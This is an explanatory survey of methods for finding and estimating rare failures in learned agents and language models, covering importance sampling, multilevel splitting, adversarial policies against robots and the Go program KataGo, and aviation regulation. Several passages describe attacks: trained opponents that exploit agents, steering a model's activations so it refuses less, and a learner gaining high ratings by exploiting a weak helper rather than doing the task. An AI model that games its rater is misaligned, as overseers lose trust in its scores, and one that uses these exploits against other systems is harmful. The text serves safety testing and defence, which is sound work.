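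The method, DisQ, adds up the differences in expected reward between every pair of agents. If three agents expect rewards of −30, −32 and −50, the total is 2 + 20 + 18 = 40. DisQ computes this total without simulation and runs the episode only if the total exceeds a threshold, set so that about one starting situation in ten qualifies.

Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in the worst 5% of those seen in random testing, so random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by definition. They ran experiments on a game in which one agent must tell another where to go, and each agent had trained its own network. A genetic search raised the failure rate to 10.8%, and adding DisQ raised it to 22.7%. The combination found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

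DisQ sometimes made the search worse. In a game where three agents with a shared network had to cover three landmarks, the genetic search reached a failure rate of 20.7% on its own but only 5.9% with DisQ. DisQ had no effect in a fighting game where the starting positions explained just 0.4% of the variation in reward. It measures disagreement only at the start, so it misses any that arises later. The definition of failure also doesn't distinguish poor coordination from one agent playing badly, so the experiments show that DisQ often finds low rewards but don't establish that it finds coordination failures.

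### Measuring how different the failures are

Ten crashes with different causes may be more useful to an engineer than a thousand with the same cause. Causes are hard to identify automatically, so researchers group failures by similarity and count the groups. Kang and colleagues counted groups of starting situations and groups of agent behaviour separately. The two counts can differ greatly, because very different starts can lead to the same failure and similar starts to different ones. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes covered 8 groups of starting situations but only 2 groups of behaviour, while QDFuzz's covered 2 groups of starting situations and 16.4 groups of behaviour.

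In sample crashes from two of the behaviour groups, the robot fell forwards in one group and backwards in the other, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences in behaviour. The number of groups a search covers still depends on how finely the method divides the failures, so Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest usually covered the most groups, but on the driving task several rivals covered more when the failures were divided into only a few groups. Lin and colleagues measured how widely all the tests were spread, including those in which the agent did not fail. This measures how thoroughly a search explores, but it can be high even if every failure is the same.

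The diversity of the failures seems to matter when engineers retrain an agent on them. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the crashes found by each method, then tested each retrained version with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, but after the walker was retrained on them, every method found 2% to 80% fewer crashes than before. After it was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more. Retraining can therefore fix known failures while making the agent less safe in other situations.

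The fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same seeds. Each evidently leaves large areas unexplored, so running several is likely to find more crashes than running one for longer.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures can be misleading. Random testing of Lin and colleagues' hill-climbing agent had found 56 failures in 100,000 tests. G-Model, the method based on a diffusion model, ran 20 searches of up to 100,000 tests each, and 19 of them found none. G-Model concentrated on the edges of the range of starting situations, but the failures were near the middle.

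The 3/n rule doesn't apply to these searches that found no failures, because they didn't draw their tests from the ordinary distribution. A tester who mistook one of them for random testing would have used the rule to conclude that the failure rate was below 0.003%. The actual rate was about 0.056%, nearly 19 times as high.

An empty search is stronger evidence that an agent is safe if the same search usually finds failures when they exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 90% of the time, an empty result lowers that chance to about 9%. If the search would find the weakness only 5% of the time, as G-Model did on the hill, the chance falls only to 49%.

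A tester can estimate this success rate by trying the search on similar agents with known failures. Uesato and colleagues' predictor found failures in all ten agents they tested, and the average search took no more than 56 episodes for any of them. If the same search ran for several hundred episodes on another agent trained in the same way and found no failures, that would be evidence that the agent is more reliable, provided that it doesn't fail in a new way. A tester who is unsure of this can make half the episodes random, and the 3/n rule still holds for that half.

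## Experiments that estimate how often an agent fails

A search that concentrates on hard situations finds failures far more often than ordinary use would, so its raw count overstates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result less weight the more the test over-represents its situation. Uesato and colleagues combined this method with their failure predictor to estimate how often their agents fail.

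### Weighting the hard situations

Write P(x) for the ordinary probability of starting situation x, and q(x) for the probability that the tester chooses it. If the outcomes of n episodes are c₁ to cₙ, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the failure probability is

(1/n) · (sum of cₜ · P(xₜ)/q(xₜ) over all n episodes).

If the tester draws a situation 50 times as often as it occurs, a failure there counts as one fiftieth. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true failure probability for any choice of q, called the proposal, as long as q is never zero where a failure is possible. The proposal affects only how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. If f(x) is the chance that the agent fails from situation x, the variance is smallest when

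q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x).

Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and the agent fails in 1% of those and in one in a million of the others. Its true failure probability is then about 0.0101%.

| Proposal proportional to | Share of hard situations | Episodes per failure | Variance compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (random testing) | 1% | 9,900 | the same |
| P·√f | 50% | 199 | 26 times smaller |
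| P·f | 99% | 101 | the same |

The last proposal finds failures fastest, but its estimates have no less variance than those from random testing. It produces a failure in an easy situation only once in about 100 million episodes, and that failure would count 10,000 times as much as one in a hard situation. Never seeing such a failure would barely affect the estimate for this agent, because easy situations cause only 1% of its failures. The estimate would be much less accurate if the neglected situations caused a large share.

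Suppose now that one situation in 1,000 belongs to a type that the predictor wrongly rates as easy, and that the agent fails in 10% of these situations, which doubles the true failure rate. With the square-root proposal, the tester sees such a failure about once in 20,000 episodes, half as often as with random testing. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 95% chance of missing these failures entirely, and its estimate is then typically about half the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, one such failure is weighted as heavily as 100 failures in hard situations, so the estimate is roughly ten times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a single test will usually give one that is too low.

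Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe several safeguards. Their predictor learned from weaker agents, so it tends to overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that assigns higher risk to situations unlike any in its training data. A tester can also replace the square root with a smaller power of f, which shifts testing towards situations predicted to be safe. Finally, a tester can run random testing alongside the weighted test and rely on the random result if it includes several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

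### Estimates for the driver and the humanoid

Uesato and colleagues drew from the best proposal by generating ordinary situations and accepting each with probability √f, using the predictor's estimate of f. In the example above, this would reject about 500 situations for every one it accepts, but a prediction takes almost no computation compared with an episode. They then measured how many episodes each method needed before 95% of its estimates fell within a factor of three of the true rate. They had established the true rate with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

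| Task | Random testing | Weighted by the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The 34-fold saving for the humanoid is much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving in the search for a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every common type of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure. The results also suggest that the predictor had no large blind spot on these two tasks, since a large blind spot would have made the estimates vary much more.

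The estimates also helped in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave a tester no basis for choosing among those 36. Using the weighted estimates, they quickly ruled out the weak versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

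Multilevel splitting needs a score for how close each input came to a failure, but it doesn't need a predictor. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the correct label, so an input is a failure if its score is at least zero.

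The tester draws 10,000 inputs at random, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and copies these until there are 10,000 again. Each copy then goes through many small random changes, and the tester accepts a change only if the score stays above the level that the survivors reached. The result is a varied sample of the inputs above that level. The tester again keeps the best tenth, and repeats the process until many of the inputs are failures. If this takes nine rounds and 2,500 of the final 10,000 inputs fail, the estimate is

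(1/10)⁹ · 0.25 = 0.00000000025,

or one in four billion. With 1,000 changes per copy in each round, the calculation takes about 90 million runs of the network. Random testing would need about 12 billion for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 specifications for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of them had counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Random testing took about three minutes each and missed eight, even with 10 billion samples. For the 328 true specifications, splitting stopped once its running estimate fell below a preset threshold and reported zero, which is evidence that failures are extremely rare but not proof.

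They also followed a digit classifier through certified training for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures at a radius of 0.2 became rarer, but failures at 0.3 started becoming more common again after about 20 passes through the data, so training for small changes did not reliably protect the network against larger ones. Checking only whether a counterexample exists could have missed this trend, because a network can have counterexamples throughout training even as their number changes.

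Splitting works only if the score rises as the search approaches a failure. Uesato and colleagues ruled it out for their agents because their only signal was whether an episode had failed. It would also fail to find a backdoor triggered only by a valid digital signature, since an almost valid signature has no more effect than a random one. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on the method when an adversary chooses the inputs.

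### A real car in simulated traffic

A crash usually depends on what other drivers do as well as on the starting situation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore applied importance sampling to the manoeuvres of surrounding cars. They took the ordinary probability of each manoeuvre from recordings of real traffic and trained a neural network to determine when to make a dangerous one more likely. If a driver would cut in with probability 0.0001 and the network raises this to 0.1, a crash that follows counts as one thousandth of a crash.

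Long episodes make the weights unstable, because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 1,000 ratios is off by 1% in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 20,000. Feng and colleagues kept most ratios at exactly 1 by letting cars drive normally except at a few critical moments. They also trained the network only on those moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

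The table shows how many test drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
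| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual cars. A computer matched the positions of the real car and the simulated traffic, so the car could crash into a virtual car without hitting anything real.

The simulated results are more convincing than the track estimates, because Feng and colleagues compared them with 234 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic. On the short highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates of different types of crash agreed with those in ordinary traffic. The track estimates have no such check, because nobody can drive 25 million laps of a test track. Their 30% margin comes from the same 156 drives as the estimate, so it isn't an independent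 check. If those drives missed an important type of crash, both the estimate and its margin would be too small.

An alternative training method in the same study led to an estimated crash rate below the true one. The network learned from traffic that it was steering, and it caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting training data with a fixed rule instead. Their tests vary only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, so the crash rates leave out the effects of weather and several other conditions.

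### Language-model outputs too rare to sample

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

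Two of the methods used importance sampling, changing the input tokens to make the target output more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), instead recorded the model's internal activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, producing about 4.3 billion artificial samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by QLD.

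Wu and Hilton nevertheless see promise in methods like QLD because they can work when no search would succeed. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose 256-bit output looks random. Finding an input that produces one particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Similarly, a good estimator might detect the risk from the model that misbehaves only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, without finding those factors. QLD is an early step toward such an estimator but is still far from being one.

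Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated a probability of zero. The scoring rule can't handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice.

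Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. It was about as accurate as QLD, or more accurate, when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD did better when they penalised underestimates more, because it usually overestimates. Wu and Hilton's original rule, for example, penalises an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one ten times too high. Penalising underestimates more is reasonable when the failure would be catastrophic. The new method also relies on a simplified description of how activations vary, and some of its estimates were far too low where that description fitted poorly.

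### Harmful answers and forecasts for larger scale

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly. They asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but with random sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

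Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by altering the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model that correctly judges which answers are harmful. Brute-force sampling also can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, where importance sampling is most likely to miss harmful answers.

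Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that estimate to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst of many questions from a much smaller sample. They first estimated, for each test question, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then took the ten highest values and fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of how rare such a question is. Suppose −ln p is 8 for the worst question in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. The line implies that it halves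 with every tenfold increase:

| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 questions could therefore foresee a serious problem at 100,000. In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes in that experiment, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, and forecasts for billions of questions would depend on the line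 staying straight much further.

### Which situations the estimate describes

All these estimates depend on an assumed distribution of situations. If hard situations made up 10% of cases instead of 1% in the first example, the same agent would fail about ten times as often. A tester who knows the new distribution can often correct for this by recalculating the weights, without running new episodes. But the new distribution is hard to know, particularly when users adapt to the model or deliberately try to make it fail. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and later questions come from the same distribution.

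An artificial distribution of prompts makes models easy to compare but may have little to do with how people use them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, then use multilevel splitting to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 queries. The estimates changed substantially when the researchers used a different model to turn the numbers into tokens. They warn against reading the results as "estimates of deployment prevalence".

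Before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with real users, removes the old model's reply and has the new model answer instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations and committed to its predictions for GPT-5.4 before seeing how that model behaved in use. When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to a post by the researchers.

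The rates were harder to predict. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found the method more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content. But on average it was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The method is also a form of random testing, so it can't measure very rare failures. The news site AlgeriaTech puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The method would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million messages, which would happen about 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily.

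## Opponents trained to beat an agent

A failure rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies once an opponent learns where the agent is weak. To test for this, researchers freeze the agent, which they call the victim, and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent that earns reward when the victim loses. They call the opponent's policy an adversarial policy. The opponent can only do what any player may do, such as move its own body or place a stone on the board, and can't tamper with the victim's observations or weights.

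Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain. Suppose T(s, a, v) gives the next state when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s. If the victim always follows a fixed policy π, the attacker faces

T(s, a, π(s)),

where a is the only free choice. The victim has become part of the environment, and any standard reinforcement-learning method can work on the problem. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

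A successful attacker gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the strongest possible opponent can win against the victim than against perfect play. Take an agent that plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. It breaks even against an opponent who plays all three equally often. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, an average gain of 0.1 per game, and no opponent can do better. In a large game nobody can calculate this maximum, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was poorly trained.

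Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, training against copies of themselves. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is a reason to expect these agents to be hard to attack.

### A runner that falls over untouched

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

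In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a finish line. The attacker, playing the blocker, dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's observations of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

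| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker's position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

The runner played worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but hiding the adversarial blocker restored its play almost completely. The attack must therefore have worked through what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone doesn't explain the result.

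The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, fewer than the best ordinary opponents. Attacks on four-legged wrestlers were much less successful. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes fewer numbers about a four-legged opponent, 15 instead of 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

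Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play normal opponents. Mixing normal opponents into the retraining mostly fixed this. New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first one. However, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which is closer to ordinary blocking than to making it fall from a distance.

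### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were far below human ability, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and they capture an opponent's connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

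The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It used that network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Human players normally agree to remove such stones, so the attack relied partly on a quirk of the rules. KataGo won all 1,000 test games once it was banned from passing early.

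The next attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones while surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group, but it fails to do so and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
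|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only fifty games, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. More search does help KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers this to 10%.

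The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a weakness, so ratings based on games between ordinary players couldn't have predicted the result. KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it trained. An attack that worked on an early version didn't work well on later ones, and the final attack didn't work well on the early version. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor learns from weaker versions of an agent, so it could miss weaknesses that emerge later in training.

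The final attack transferred to two other superhuman programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs.

People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's game records and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way.

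### Three defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

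In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against such attackers. The first was KataGo's own training on constructed positions, which by then had run much longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed against each defence. Compute is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the victim's.

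| Defence | New attack | Compute | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | ring | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds | ring, continued from round eight | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
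| Nine rounds | ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

For comparison, a copy of the victim would win half its games and need 100% of the victim's compute.

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the December ring attack to the training data. Against the network from May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, down from a 91% win rate, and the ring attacker won 3%, down from 65%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days. It won 75% of games against the May network, whose training had used about 41,500 GPU-days.

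The nine-round defence shows the same pattern. The final victim beat every attacker from earlier rounds but not the new ones. The ring attacks differ mainly in the shape of the small group inside the ring, and a human player would answer them all the same way, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately. The separately trained attacker discovered rings even though it started from a version that had not yet done so. More search cut this attacker's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play, since the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the hardened one at equal search.

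The 467% figure for the vision transformer overstates how much compute the attack needed. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the attacker's total includes its original training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days. The attack's success is good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays opponents with its own blind spots gets little training signal to correct them.

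A mixture of both designs may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a mixed network on 24 recorded games of the ring attack, and the measured chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. But these games came from an attacker trained against KataGo. KataGo's own defences also did well against old attacks, so this test can't show how well the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

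### Newer agents and newer networks

Later work has found the same weakness in other agents, with one partial exception. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that attackers trained against frozen agents in a two-player game succeeded in 90% to 96% of episodes. The frozen agents included some trained in a league, a varied pool of opponents that researchers had hoped would be safer than plain self-play.

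*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker and learned by a form of self-play designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. The researchers trained attackers against frozen versions of Solly from different stages of its training. The attackers won less against later versions, down to about 0.25 units per round in a small three-player game. Exploitability can therefore fall as an agent improves, if the training method is designed to reduce it. However, the attackers' winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

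The newest network Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's training log lists much stronger networks since then, up to April 2026, and according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo has also adopted a transformer design. Win rates against the older networks don't carry over to these. But neither greater strength nor a transformer removed the weakness in 2024, so neither is much reason to assume it is gone now.

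### Training with an opponent that pushes

The nine-round defence resembles an older method for making robots cope with conditions that their simulator gets wrong. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent together with an opponent that pushes it at chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet. The idea is that errors in mass or friction act like extra forces, so an agent that withstands the worst pushes should withstand the errors too. If R(μ, ν) is the agent's total reward when it follows policy μ and the opponent follows ν, the aim is to find

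the maximum over μ of the minimum over ν of R(μ, ν).

An exact solution would guarantee the agent a minimum average reward against every opponent with the same limits on its force. Pinto and colleagues approximate this solution by alternately training the agent and the opponent, keeping the other fixed each time. They trained 50 agents per task this way. In four of five simulated tasks, these agents earned more on average than ordinarily trained ones, even when no opponent pushed them. They also generally coped better with changes in mass and friction, and did better when the researchers stopped training them and trained new opponents against them.

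These are measured rewards, and the alternating procedure doesn't guarantee them. Suppose the agent picks x and the opponent picks y, both between −1 and 1, and the agent's reward is x·y. The safe choice is x = 0, which guarantees a reward of 0. But if the opponent starts at y = 1, the agent learns x = 1. The opponent then switches to y = −1, the agent follows with x = −1, the opponent returns to y = 1, and the cycle never ends. After each of its turns, the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 against the current opponent, but its worst-case reward is −1.

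Training with neural networks can fail in the same way. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier findings that the method can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the simplest standard case in control theory. Even if training stabilizes, it prepares the agent only for the best opponent it found, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. Raising the limit on the opponent's force doesn't solve this, because an opponent that is too strong can make the task impossible. Huang, Xu and colleagues also note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) that the usual formulation can produce overcautious agents.

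### Average skill and the attacker's access

Wang and colleagues conclude that great skill on average doesn't make an agent reliable in the worst case. Their evidence is strong because KataGo was far better than any human, Go gives an attacker only a limited set of legal moves, and every game in KataGo's training was against an opponent trying to win. Professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, no one had exploited the weakness. More search consistently made KataGo harder to beat, so the evidence doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

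A more reassuring reading is that the attackers had advantages that a developer can deny them. They played against a frozen agent for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days and could query its network at will. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit queries, watch for repeated probing, or keep updating the model while someone tries to learn its weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues list defences that keep updating the model as a promising direction.

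Limiting access to an agent protects it less than it seems to if a similar system is public. Researchers discovered the ring attack on the public system KataGo, and players later used it against FineArt, whose code is closed. Once people understood the strategy, they could use it without access to the network.

The developer can also search for attacks before an adversary does. Defending against any one known attack took little compute, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Methods that find attacks with less compute would therefore let a developer train against many more of them. So far, each round has made the next attack harder but has not prevented it, and a small research group could obtain the 293 GPU-days spent on the May 2024 network.

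Training can give an attacker long access to a fixed agent. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* considers an AI system trained to earn high ratings from a helper system. If the helper has a weakness like KataGo's, the learner may get a higher rating by exploiting it than by doing the task. One commenter doubted that this is a serious problem and expected it mainly to make learning somewhat less efficient. The Go experiments can't settle this disagreement because their attackers trained only to win against a fixed victim, while a developer can correct the helper during training.

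## What the record of fielded aircraft and vehicles shows

Regulators of aircraft and cars judge learned systems that will carry people mostly on evidence other than proof. Aviation authorities examine a design before it enters service. In the United States, car manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet safety standards without needing federal approval first, and the regulator investigates when something goes wrong. Most public evidence about airborne networks therefore concerns how engineers built and checked them, while driverless cars also have a record of miles and crashes.

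### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation software is graded by the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would be minor. On large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, so authorities have long relied on evidence about how engineers developed the software. For the most critical functions, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and run tests that exercise all of it.

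Tracing code to requirements and measuring code coverage both reveal little about a neural network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) points out that individual weights and layers don't correspond to requirements. Full code coverage is also too easy to reach, because almost any input passes through the same multiplications. A network can reach full coverage and still contain unintended behaviour.

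The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with guidance on "learning assurance". According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the guidance's objectives include numerical bounds on how well a network generalises and verification against a formal specification. Applicants also need evidence that the network stays stable in all its intended operating conditions, including rare ones. A proof can supply some of this evidence, but Cofer also lists ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data as ways to argue that a simple network has no unintended behaviour.

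When EASA (2026) briefed Asian and Pacific aviation authorities on its approach that September, it did not mention formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques for software and hardware. It suggested asking applicants how they verified a model's robustness, whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how they will detect declining performance in service. The amount of evidence should match the risk, so an AI tool may not need formal approval if, for example, someone independently checks everything it produces.

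Most of this is still guidance or proposals. EASA published its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is supposed to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for designs that existing rules don't cover.

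Regulation of reinforcement learning is further behind. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA added reinforcement learning to a draft of its guidance, along with advanced automation that may operate with no person present. A company that wants to fly a policy trained with reinforcement learning therefore has draft guidance but no proposed specifications.

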